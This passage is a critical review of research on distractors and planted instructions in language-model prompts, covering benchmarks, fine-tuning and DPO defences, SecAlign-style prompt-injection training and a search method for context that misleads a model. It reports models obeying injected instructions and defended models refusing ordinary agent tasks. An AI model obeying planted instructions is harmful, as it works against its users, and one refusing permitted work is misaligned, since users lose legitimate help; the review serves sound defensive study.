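The paper's formal definition of a safe swap is too loose. It allows two steps to change places if neither is a direct prerequisite of the other. Steps 1 and 4 qualify, because step 4's only direct prerequisites are steps 2 and 3, but swapping steps 1 and 4 would put the derivation of F before every step that supports it. The procedure avoids this mistake because it keeps each step after all its direct and indirect prerequisites.

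How much freedom a solution allows is measurable as

TFI = number of valid orders / n!

where TFI stands for topological freedom index and n is the number of steps. In the example, 2 of the 24 possible orders are valid, so the index is 0.08. About half of FOLIO's solutions have an index below 0.1, while 44% of RuleTaker's are above 0.9. When the researchers ignored the graph and shuffled steps at random, accuracy on FOLIO problems with shuffled premises fell by 7.6 points for Llama-3-8B and 4.7 for Llama-2-13B, compared with valid shuffles. The damage was mostly smaller on the other two datasets, where fewer shuffles break a dependency.

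The table gives average accuracy over the three datasets, first with the premises in their original order and then with them shuffled.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62.9 / 61.8 | 54.9 / 52.9 | 44.2 / 44.5 |
| Answers only, plus shuffled premises | 70.7 / 69.0 | 63.1 / 62.6 | 58.7 / 58.4 |
| Written solutions | 66.5 / 64.7 | 64.6 / 61.6 | 65.1 / 62.9 |
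| Written solutions, plus shuffled steps | 68.6 / 67.5 | 66.3 / 63.0 | 68.1 / 67.4 |

Adding shuffled premises to the training data raised accuracy for every model on every dataset but made little difference to the models' sensitivity to order. In models trained only on answers, shuffling the test premises lowered accuracy by about one point on average, and it still did after training on shuffled premises. The original order in these datasets may not be the order in which a proof uses the premises, so the test may compare one arbitrary order with another. Chen and colleagues compared proof order with other orders and found much larger losses.

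Most of the gain probably comes from more varied training text. Without the shuffled copies, a model trains on each problem four times in identical form and may start to memorise it. Models trained with shuffled copies still did better after the same number of training steps, so longer training doesn't explain the gain, but reduced memorisation still could. Mistral's gains are the largest mainly because its training on answers alone had failed. That training left it close to chance, with 25% on LogicNLI, which has four possible answers, and 53% on RuleTaker, which has two.

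The results also seem to vary a lot between training runs. In another experiment, the researchers grouped shuffled premise orders by Kendall's tau and trained on one narrow range at a time. Accuracy on RuleTaker differed by as much as 18 points between neighbouring ranges, with no clear trend. Given this variation, a gain for one model on one dataset means little, although the gains from shuffled premises are too consistent to be chance.

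Noise may also explain why adding more shuffled copies helped only up to a point. RuleTaker accuracy rose from 77.3% with one copy per problem to 83.5% with three, then fell to 77.7% with five. Shuffling both premises and steps did worse than shuffling steps alone in 15 of 18 comparisons, a result that is harder to attribute to noise. The researchers suggest that making both changes at once makes it harder for the model to recognize that the problems are equivalent.

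Each model was trained and tested on the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit extends to other problems. A stricter test would train a model on RuleTaker, then compare proof order with reverse order on Chen and colleagues' twelve-rule proofs. If training had taught the model to handle any order, the gap between the two orders would shrink.

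## Training models to ignore tasks and instructions placed in their context

A distractor can also be a second task, or a sentence that reads like an instruction. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who asks a model to translate English maths problems into Chinese. The model may solve a problem instead of translating it.

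The DIM-Bench benchmark combines four requests (rewrite, proofread, translate, change the style) with five kinds of text that contain a task of their own. Across its 2,000 cases, Llama-3.1-8B did what the user asked 16% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 44% of the time. The hardest texts were long passages that ended in a question. The 8B model never processed one correctly, and the 70B model did so only in 9% of translations. Telling models to ignore instructions in the text helped but didn't solve the problem.

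### Why training for helpfulness has this effect

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it on requests paired with good answers. In nearly all of these examples, the user wants any question in the prompt answered, so the model learns to answer the questions it finds there. This habit causes errors when the user pastes in text that contains a question. The request and the pasted text reach the model as one sequence of tokens. A heading such as "text to translate" is part of that sequence, and the model has to learn that the heading changes how to treat the text after it.

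Training for reasoning may strengthen a model's habit of doing tasks placed in its context, because it rewards the model for solving problems. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, compared a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They conclude that this training made the model more distractible, but their table shows the reverse. The table's column labels are probably swapped, since switching them makes the numbers match the text. Even if the conclusion is right, it rests on a single pair of models.

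### Building examples of resisted and unresisted distraction

The distractors in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' study contain an unrelated task, such as a competition maths problem or a logic puzzle, and an instruction that conflicts with the original request. They can sharply reduce accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89.2% to under 1%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model must usually have obeyed the added instruction rather than just become confused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy stayed at or above 84.9%.

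Even without an unrelated task, conflicting instructions also reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to below 1%. The task mattered more for Deepseek-Llama-8B, a smaller model, whose accuracy was 50.4% with such instructions alone and 17.1% with a coding exercise.

To train models against these distractors, the researchers built a dataset in five steps:

1. They took ordinary prompts from a public training collection, Tulu 3, and inserted a distractor of varying type and position into each.
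2. Three reasoning models answered every prompt three times.
3. One of the three, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 4 against a reference and flagged signs of distraction. An undistracted answer with a score of 4 could become a "chosen" answer, and one with a score of 0 a "rejected" answer. Obeying the distractor counted as 0.
4. In a step called rejection sampling, they discarded prompts on which all the models succeeded and kept those with mixed results.
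5. Human annotators and GPT-OSS-120B compared the answers in each pair. A pair survived only if the chosen answer was more faithful to the question, more correct in its steps, more complete and more concise.

A prompt is useful only if some models handle it well and others fail, because training needs both a good and a bad answer to it. The final check also requires the chosen answer to be more concise, so the pairs train models to be brief as well as to resist distraction. GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the answers it judged, so the data may favour its style.

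The result was 1,500 pairs for maths, coding and instruction following, plus 5,100 chosen answers for supervised fine-tuning.

### Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the chosen answers. If x is the prompt with its distractor, y_c the chosen answer and π_θ(y | x) the probability the model gives to answer y, SFT minimises

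L_SFT = −E[log π_θ(y_c | x)]

where E is the average over the training examples. The loss falls as the chosen answers become more probable.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the rejected answer, y_d. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before this training, π_ref, and minimises

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_d | x) / π_ref(y_d | x)))]

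where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how strongly a change in the probabilities affects the loss. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried each method alone and then both in sequence, using the SFT model as the frozen copy for DPO. The table shows average accuracy in percent across five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, maths, following explicit instructions such as length limits, tool use, and judging which of two answers is better.

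| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after both | Distracted, before | After DPO | After SFT | After both | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-Llama-8B | 58.7 | 59.7 | 30.0 | 29.5 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.4 | 76.0 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 51.9 | 52.3 | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.0 | 76.7 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 56.5 | 57.8 | 64% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 59.6 | 59.3 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 51% |

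(For Deepseek-Llama-8B on the instruction benchmark, the paper prints 56.6% after both stages, which is the sum of three scores. The table uses their average, 18.9%.)

SFT produced nearly all of the gain. DPO slightly lowered every average when used alone and added between 0.4 and 1.7 points after SFT. One possible reason is that the DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers change relative to each other, so the loss can fall while the chosen answer remains very unlikely. DPO also had less than a third as many examples as SFT, so the comparison is not even.

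The gains varied widely between tasks. With both stages, Qwen3-8B rose from 4.5% to 57.8% on distracted knowledge questions and from 31.5% to 51.1% on tool use, close to its clean score of 55.6%. On the instruction benchmark, it rose only from 37.1% to 46.8%, far below its clean score of 85.0%. The cause of the remaining errors is unclear. When the distractor was a maths problem, the trained model failed more than half of the instruction tests, but the judge found signs of distraction in only 14% of its answers.

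As with the maths distractors in the previous section, the main doubt is what the models learned. All three types of distractor in this test had appeared in the training data. The researchers introduced them with stock phrases, so a model that had learned to skip text with that wording would also score well. They could easily have checked this by leaving one type out of training.

### Stray notes in ordinary documents

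Instructions can end up in a prompt without anyone intending to mislead the model. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu et al., 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark built from texts with leftover comments, to-do notes and fragments of software menus. In one example, the user asks for the names, places, times and events in a report about a server failure. Colleagues' comments below the report ask for lines of at most 15 characters, a particular style of Python code, and a numbered list for the weekly summary. The model should extract the information and treat the comments as part of the document.

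Each text contains three such notes, drawn from more than 40 types. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the texts, the reference answers and five criteria for each text: one for the main task, one for each note and one for the format. GPT-4o judged the answers, and a model passed only if its answer met all five criteria.

The main finding is that larger models did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. Without reasoning, the pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter model. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models use the text's structure to identify the real content and treat the notes as directions for handling it, while smaller models process everything as one block.

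The scoring may exaggerate the trend. A numbered list is a natural way to present names from a report, so a model could fail that criterion without following the comment. If larger models use more formatting, they would fail this way more often.

Inverse scaling also isn't universal. In DIM-Bench, the larger Llama model did far better than the smaller one. This may differ from results that show inverse scaling because of the distractors, since a passing comment is easier to overlook than a complete maths problem, or because of the model family. Reasoning lowered pass rates for Qwen3 models that use all their weights for every token (up to about 32 billion parameters), but raised them for three models that use only some of their weights at a time, including the largest. Commercial models such as GPT-5.1 generally did better, though none was fully robust.

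### Do models already favour the undistracted answer?

Su and colleagues argue that they do, on the basis of perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)))

The researchers took 131 texts on which the largest Qwen3 model had failed badly and used six smaller Qwen3 models to measure the perplexity of its failed answers and of the reference answers. A perplexity of 4 means a model gave each token a probability of 1/4 on average (the geometric mean).

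The reference answers had lower average perplexity than the failed answers in all six. The ratio of failed to reference perplexity was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Su and colleagues conclude that models already prefer the undistracted answer, that this preference weakens as models get larger, and that reinforcement learning could strengthen it.

This argument has several problems. The failed answers came from a Qwen3 model, and larger Qwen3 models probably write more like it, which would lower the ratio even if they were no more distractible. Each model's own answers also had lower perplexity than the references. For Qwen3-8B, the perplexities were 1.61 and 4.00, although nearly half of its answers failed the test when the request and text came in one message. It would be better to compare each model's own distracted answers with its undistracted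 ones.

Perplexity also averages over tokens, whereas the probability of a whole answer depends on its length. Suppose a correct answer has 200 tokens and a perplexity of 4, while a distracted one has 50 tokens and a perplexity of 5.8. Their probabilities are about 10^(−120) and 10^(−38), so the distracted answer is far more likely. This matters because some of the notes ask for very short output.

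### Reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B

Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 new texts from the same pipeline. The reward was the share of the five criteria that an answer met, so an answer that resisted two of the three notes earned more than one that resisted none. This reward depends only on the final answer, unlike the one described in the next section, which is for finding relevant evidence.

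| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Request and text in one message | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| Text first, request in a later message | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| Request in the system prompt | 60.0 | 75.5 |
| IFBench, ordinary instructions | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| IFEval, ordinary instructions | 82.1 | 83.0 |

The largest gain came when the request was in the system prompt, even though every training example had the request and text in one message. The model therefore learned something that doesn't depend on the layout. It is unknown whether the training also works on new kinds of notes, because the training and test texts came from the same pool. The 2.9-point gain in the second row could be chance if the test set has only a few hundred texts.

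Scores on ordinary instructions did not fall. The paper does not report pass rates for the same texts without the notes, so it is unknown how much of the lost performance the training recovered.

The perplexity ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51. After training, Qwen3-8B had a higher average pass rate than the smallest Qwen3 model (69.3% against 66.0%) despite a much lower ratio. So the ratio explains little of the difference in how well models resist distraction.

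### When the text in the context should count

A user may want the model to follow instructions in a document. For example, someone could paste in the server report and ask the model to apply the comments before filing it. The model should then follow the same comments it should otherwise ignore. Neither Zhang, Xu and colleagues nor Su and colleagues tested this. IFBench and IFEval can't show whether a model fails at this, because their instructions come directly from the user. The natural test would pair each document with two requests, one that asks the model to follow the comments and one that doesn't.

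Training models to ignore instructions in their context may make them slightly worse at using tools, which requires acting on information in the context. In experiments by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, all four models scored 1.0 to 4.0 points lower on clean tool-use tasks after SFT and DPO, although their averages over all five benchmarks barely changed. The choice of training data could explain the drop equally well, because it also covered maths, coding and instruction following but not tool use.

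Some models trained to resist planted instructions also ignore the user's own. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, gave 97 agent tasks to versions of Llama-3-8B. A version trained with SecAlign refused to take the first step in 47% of tasks, before it had read any outside text. It completed 63.9% of the tasks, compared with 86.6% for the original model. A version trained with another method, StruQ, produced an unusable first action in 69% of tasks but still completed 80.4%, so many of its errors may have come from an unfamiliar prompt format. Meta SecAlign, a later defence built on Llama 3.1, completed 85.6%, which suggests such training need not make a model much worse at these tasks.

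But Meta SecAlign has a less visible drawback. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) planted questions in texts that a model had to translate, edit or search. In one case, the task is to list the universities in a text, and the planted question is which state Stanford is in. A model that answers "California" has followed the question. A model that adds Stanford to the list has correctly treated the question as part of the text, while one that leaves Stanford out has ignored text that the task needed.

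Llama 3.1 8B followed the planted question in 49.1% of cases and ignored it in 7.7%. With Meta SecAlign, it followed the question in 0.7% of cases but ignored it in 26.1%. None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning level did well on both measures. Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from 2026, followed the question in 14.8% of cases and ignored it in 32.3%. The ignore rates measure how often models drop text they should process, not how often they disobey an instruction in the text that the user wants followed.

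Further training removed much of the loss. Hermon and colleagues applied DPO to the 8-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign model, using preference pairs that ranked processing the planted text above ignoring it, and ignoring it above following it. On editing tasks, which were not included in this training, the share of planted questions that the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still followed about 1% of them. Training can therefore teach a model to resist an instruction while still processing the text that contains it.

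When it remains unclear whether a passage is safe, the best choice depends on what each mistake would cost. If the passage is harmful with probability α, Hermon and colleagues show that dropping it is better when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

where C_fid is the cost of losing harmless text and C_sec the cost of following a harmful instruction. If the second mistake is nine times as costly as the first, the model should drop any passage with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If the costs are the other way round, as they might be for a translator, the threshold is 90%.

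## Prompting, context editing and training tested on the same models

Unlike most of the researchers discussed so far, Lee and colleagues compared several types of remedy on the same three open models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They built a benchmark for the comparison, NoisyBench, and a training set, NoisyInstruct.

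### Eleven datasets and three kinds of distractor

NoisyBench has 2,766 questions from eleven existing datasets. It tests models on each question alone and after each of three distractors: 100 unrelated documents, 20 conversations between other people and a chatbot, and a hard negative. Most distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens.

The three datasets that supply documents already had hard negatives. In one example, the question is which team was the first to win back-to-back Asian Cup titles. One passage states that South Korea won in 1956 and 1960, while the hard negative states that Japan has won the most titles. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard negatives for the other datasets.

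The table gives the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the seven models tested without a remedy.

| Dataset | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA (search questions) | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| MultihopRAG (combining documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| MuSiQue (combining documents) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBEH-Mini (logic) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
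| AIME25 (competition maths) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Self-Awareness (alignment) | 97.9 | 85.4 | 76.3 | 92.1 |
| Survival-Instinct (alignment) | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| TauBench Retail (tool use) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| TauBench Airline (tool use) | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |

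Hard negatives lowered Gemini's scores by about 50 points on three datasets but by less than 5 on SealQA and AIME25. On BBQ, its score fell from 94.0% to 60.5% with hard negatives but only to 90.0% with random documents. Lee and colleagues cite the larger drop as evidence that even random text can make a model misbehave, although random text didn't cause it.

Some of the BBQ hard negatives may be relevant evidence rather than distractors. The correct answer to the BBQ questions that the paper prints is that there isn't enough information, and a passage about the people in the question could supply what is missing. One question asks whether Noor Al-Mutairi or Miguel Aguilar strictly obeys their husband. A model got it wrong after reasoning from an added story in which Noor listened to her husband and accepted his view. The model's reasoning on the clean version mentions an instruction that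 each document "advocates for one specific option". If the added documents do argue for particular options, part of the measured loss comes from models responding reasonably to evidence.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also appears to have checked the hard negatives, and the check removed only 2.7% of the samples. The published prompts for this check are poorly suited to long passages because they define a distractor as a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, which must be a date if the correct answer is a date.

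### How one tool-use score drives the 80% drop

Lee and colleagues average the eleven scores s_1 to s_11 with the harmonic mean:

H = 11 / (1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + … + 1/s_11)

A score near zero adds a very large term to the sum in H's denominator, which pulls H towards zero whatever the other ten scores are. The headline drop of up to 80% comes from the Llama distillation with hard negatives, where H fell from 32.4 to 6.3. The retail score there fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, and the term for that 0.8% makes up 72% of the sum.

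Most retail scores in the paper are close to multiples of 1/115, so the 0.8% score probably represents one solved task. With two solved tasks, the reported drop in the harmonic mean would have been about 69% instead of 80.6%, and with none it would have been 100%. The loss is smaller but still large when measured by the ordinary mean of the eleven scores, which fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harmonic mean fell by 38% and the ordinary mean by 29%.

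The individual scores also measure different things. On the two tool-use datasets, a model must succeed on all of several attempts. On the others, it usually needs only one success among several samples, with eight samples where the original benchmark sets no number. Random guessing among four options would succeed at least once in eight tries 90% of the time, so GPQA scores as low as 17% are hard to explain. Those scores may come from fewer samples, or the models may often have given no usable answer.

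### The prompt, the context editors and the training data

The prompt in this comparison uses the Corpus-in-Context format, which is meant to help a model find and use passages in a large collection. The prompt is therefore a different remedy from the instruction Shi and colleagues tested.

Of the three context-editing systems, GEPA repeatedly refines the prompt, Dynamic Cheatsheet builds up notes in an external memory, and ACE organises its advice into a playbook of up to 80,000 tokens. Gemini 3 did the editing in all three.

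None of them clearly improved accuracy, although the paper reports the results only in a bar chart. Lee and colleagues explain that the editors often removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded needed information, but they don't count these errors. These systems mainly improve the instructions and notes that accompany a problem, so the result doesn't show that having a model rewrite each problem fails.

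NoisyInstruct starts from questions and answers that Nvidia had collected for training, covering maths, coding, science, conversation and safety. It pairs each question with a distractor, a hint, both or neither. A hint is a short encyclopedia-style text that helps with the question without giving the answer. For example, one question asks for a + b + c + d, where y = ax + b and y = cx + d are the two lines through (2, −12) that touch a given parabola. The hint is that the total depends only on the sum of the two slopes, so the slopes don't have to be found individually.

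The random documents and chats in NoisyInstruct come from different sources than those in NoisyBench, which makes it harder for a trained model to do well on the benchmark by recognising familiar text. The hard negatives are less independent because the same procedure produced them for both sets.

In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to write out the helpful reference as well as the answer. For reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues used GRPO with a reward for a correct answer in a valid format, then added a second reward for finding the helpful passage. The charts show about 140 training steps of 32 prompts each, or about 4,500 prompts, which matches the size of the smallest of NoisyInstruct's four versions. These prompts had at most 4,096 tokens, so any gain on NoisyBench extends to much longer distractors than those used in training.

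### How RARE scores a chain of thought

The added reward is called the Rationale-Aware Reward, or RARE. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the useful information between a pair of reference tags. A judge model compares this text with the known helpful passage and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. (The paper names gpt-oss-20b as the judge in one place and gpt-oss-120b in another.)

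Rewarding only the answer can reinforce a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning. Suppose a model answers the Asian Cup question three times. In the first attempt it quotes the passage about 1956 and 1960 and answers South Korea. In the second it overlooks the passage but guesses South Korea, and in the third it follows the other passage and answers Japan. The answer rewards are 1, 1 and 0. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, here 2/3, so it reinforces the first two attempts equally. If RARE adds an equal reward for the quotation, the totals are 2, 1 and 0 and the average is 1. Training then reinforces the first attempt and discourages the third, but does neither to the second.

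A wrong answer also gets the same answer reward whether the model was misled or didn't know enough. Lee and colleagues sampled only three answers per prompt, and if all three are wrong, every reward is 0 and GRPO gets no training signal. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will get the same answer reward on all three attempts about half the time (0.2³ + 0.8³ = 0.52). With RARE, an attempt that found the right passage but then made a mistake still gets a higher reward than one that didn't find it.

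RARE's advantage could therefore come partly from more frequent feedback, not only from less distraction. Training with the answer reward alone but more samples per prompt would be a useful control. RARE also has nothing to compare the quotation with when a prompt contains no helpful passage. And a model might earn the reward by quoting a long stretch of the prompt, including the distractor, unless the judge rejects such quotations.

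### What each remedy achieved

The table gives the harmonic means.

| Model | Distractor | No remedy | Prompt | Fine-tuning | GRPO, answer reward | GRPO with RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Random chat | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Llama distillation | Random documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
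| Llama distillation | Random chat | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| Llama distillation | Hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random documents | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random chat | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negatives | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

(In the first row, the January 2026 version of the paper prints 55.5 for RARE, a gain of 55%. The eleven scores behind it give 44.6, a gain of 25%. Most of RARE's advantage over the answer reward in that row comes from BBEH-Mini, where the scores were 33.4% and 15.9%. With the other two kinds of distractor, RARE's BBEH-Mini score was only about 22%.)

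The prompt made little difference to the Qwen models. With hard negatives, it more than doubled the distilled Llama model's harmonic mean, but the arithmetic mean rose only from 26.8 to 33.2. Most of that rise came from the Self-Awareness and Survival-Instinct questions, while the airline score fell from 22% to 10%.

Fine-tuning lowered the harmonic mean in eight of the nine rows. Lee and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier abilities. If they are right, the fine-tuned models should also do worse on clean questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B's AIME25 score with hard negatives fell from 55.3% to 30.6%, which is consistent with a general loss of ability. For the Llama distillation with random documents, however, fine-tuning raised the ordinary mean from 36.2 to 41.3, while the harmonic mean fell because the retail score dropped from 1.7% to 1.1%.

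Fine-tuning did much better in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' experiments, but their test was easier, with the same types of distractor as in training.

GRPO with RARE had the highest harmonic mean in every row. Across the 99 individual scores, it beat GRPO with the answer reward 73 times and lost 22 times, by an average of 2.3 points. The next table gives the scores with hard negatives. Each cell lists the score with no remedy, then with GRPO and the answer reward, then with GRPO and RARE.

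| Dataset | Llama distillation, clean | Llama distillation | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA | 36.0 | 21.1 → 26.9 → 22.8 | 33.1 → 31.8 → 36.7 | 37.5 → 40.5 → 42.5 |
| MultihopRAG | 73.0 | 26.0 → 47.0 → 45.0 | 29.0 → 28.0 → 32.0 | 61.0 → 63.3 → 65.3 |
| MuSiQue | 60.0 | 8.1 → 34.3 → 30.3 | 17.5 → 22.4 → 20.5 | 46.5 → 50.3 → 51.9 |
| BBEH-Mini | 17.2 | 9.6 → 14.5 → 15.4 | 18.3 → 18.1 → 22.3 | 20.0 → 23.3 → 25.4 |
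| AIME25 | 41.0 | 26.7 → 37.8 → 42.3 | 14.4 → 27.2 → 25.5 | 55.3 → 52.2 → 54.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30.0 | 27.4 → 37.1 → 38.1 | 20.8 → 29.5 → 36.8 | 50.9 → 50.2 → 53.3 |
| Self-Awareness | 80.3 | 51.0 → 80.0 → 87.7 | 72.3 → 85.3 → 86.9 | 81.5 → 80.1 → 82.1 |
| Survival-Instinct | 76.5 | 41.0 → 77.6 → 83.1 | 59.7 → 77.2 → 76.3 | 65.7 → 63.9 → 64.9 |
| BBQ | 73.0 | 61.0 → 58.1 → 69.3 | 68.7 → 72.3 → 76.7 | 74.4 → 76.9 → 80.1 |
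| TauBench Retail | 10.2 | 0.8 → 6.3 → 7.2 | 13.0 → 23.1 → 22.4 | 21.9 → 19.8 → 21.3 |
| TauBench Airline | 36.0 | 22.0 → 17.1 → 25.7 | 31.4 → 33.5 → 35.3 | 38.7 → 38.3 → 38.3 |

The reported 306% gain from the Llama distillation is a 58% gain in ordinary mean accuracy, from 26.8 to 42.4. The distillation recovered 72% of the accuracy lost to hard negatives and 74% of that lost to random documents, but only 15% of that lost to random chat. Training with the answer reward alone recovered 60% of the loss from hard negatives and 52% of the loss from random documents, but the ordinary mean with random chat fell slightly.

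Some of this recovery probably comes from the model improving overall rather than becoming less distractible. On AIME25, GPQA and two of the alignment datasets, the trained Llama distillation did better with hard negatives in the prompt than the untrained model did without them. Self-Awareness and Survival-Instinct account for almost half of its total gain. It recovered much less on the three datasets with documents (11% on SealQA, 40% on MultihopRAG and 43% on MuSiQue). RARE trains models to find a helpful passage among misleading ones, and these three datasets are the closest to that task, yet training with the answer reward alone did better on all of them.

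Lee and colleagues report that models trained with RARE also did better on clean questions, which makes it harder to tell what the distractors in the training data contributed. Running GRPO on the same questions without distractors would help separate the effect of the distractors from the effect of GRPO training itself.

The gains for Qwen3-30B-A3B are only 2 to 7% in the harmonic mean, or about two points in the ordinary mean. For both Qwen models, the scores without a remedy differ from those in the paper's main benchmark results. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B scored 59.3% on AIME25 in the benchmark results but 14.4% in this comparison, and only 25.5% after training with RARE. Qwen3-30B-A3B's MultihopRAG score was instead higher in this comparison, at 61.0% against 28.0%. Different output limits or numbers of samples might explain these differences. The Llama distillation's scores match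 in both places, so its recovered shares are more trustworthy.

### Tools, longer reasoning and larger models

Giving the three models tools such as a retriever and a calculator raised their scores on clean questions but lowered them with every kind of distractor. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models relied too heavily on the tools' outputs and carried early mistakes into later steps.

Longer reasoning didn't help either. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on all four datasets they examined, including two where longer answers were more accurate on clean questions. A model that is already confused may write more, so cutting the reasoning short might not help.

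Larger Qwen3 models lost less accuracy to distractors, although the benefit was small beyond 8 billion parameters. Su and colleagues found the opposite trend in Qwen3 models when the distractors were stray notes.

### Searching for the most distracting context

In NoisyBench, every model gets the same distractors. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, instead search for context that makes a particular model fail. One of their questions asks how many people died from terrorism worldwide in 2017. The correct answer is 26,000, but a model chose 2,600 after the search added two sentences, one about a deadly earthquake and one about a drop in terrorist incidents in Southeast Asia. (The second sentence is arguably weak evidence for a lower number.)

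The search uses two models, a proxy that writes the added context and a victim that answers. It works on multiple-choice questions as follows:

1. For each wrong option, the proxy adds context meant to lead the victim to that option.
2. Automatic checks discard any version that changes the question's meaning or makes it too long.
3. The victim answers each remaining version several times, and r is the share of correct answers. If r is 0, the version joins the collection of successful distractors.
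4. Every other version gets a value

   V = exp(2 / r) / depth

   where depth is the number of rounds of added context. The proxy then adds more context to the version with the highest value.

A version with r = 1/2 after one round has a value of about 55, while one with r = 1/4 after two rounds has a value of about 1,490, so the search strongly favours versions that already confuse the victim model. Removing r from the formula only reduced the search's success rate from 59% of questions to 53%, so most of its success seems to come from trying many contexts.

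Accuracy fell from 82% to 37% on average across seven models and four question sets. The 45% drop the paper reports is therefore in percentage points, and the relative drop is 55%. The average loss was 58 points on CommonsenseQA, 57 on OpenbookQA, 38 on MMLU and 29 on TruthfulQA.

These figures are for the worst context a search could find, not a typical distractor. In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues had a model add interfering context once, without a search. The last column shows results with an added instruction to focus on the key parts of the question.

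| Model | Clean (%) | Added once (%) | After search (%) | After search, with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.0 | 76.0 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 86.0 | 79.0 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7 | 62.0 | 24.7 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.0 | 81.0 | 33.4 | 34.3 |
| o1-mini | 86.0 | 77.0 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 85.0 | 39.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9 | 82.0 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

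Context added once lowered average accuracy by 7 points, and context from the search lowered it by 52. Restating the question at greater length, with no distractor, lowered it by 9 points, so even the 7-point drop may be due more to wording than to distraction.

Huang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini did worse on context from its own search (18.5%) than from GPT-4o's search (23.5%), and concluded that a model knows its own weaknesses best. Selection is a simpler explanation, because each model served as both proxy and victim in these tests, so GPT-4o-mini's search kept the versions that GPT-4o-mini had failed.

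### Prompting against targeted training

The instruction raised average accuracy by only half a point, recovering about 1% of the loss, and slightly lowered the scores of o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A similar instruction helped much more on GSM-IC, perhaps because its distractors come from fixed templates, whereas the search keeps the distractors that most often mislead the model.

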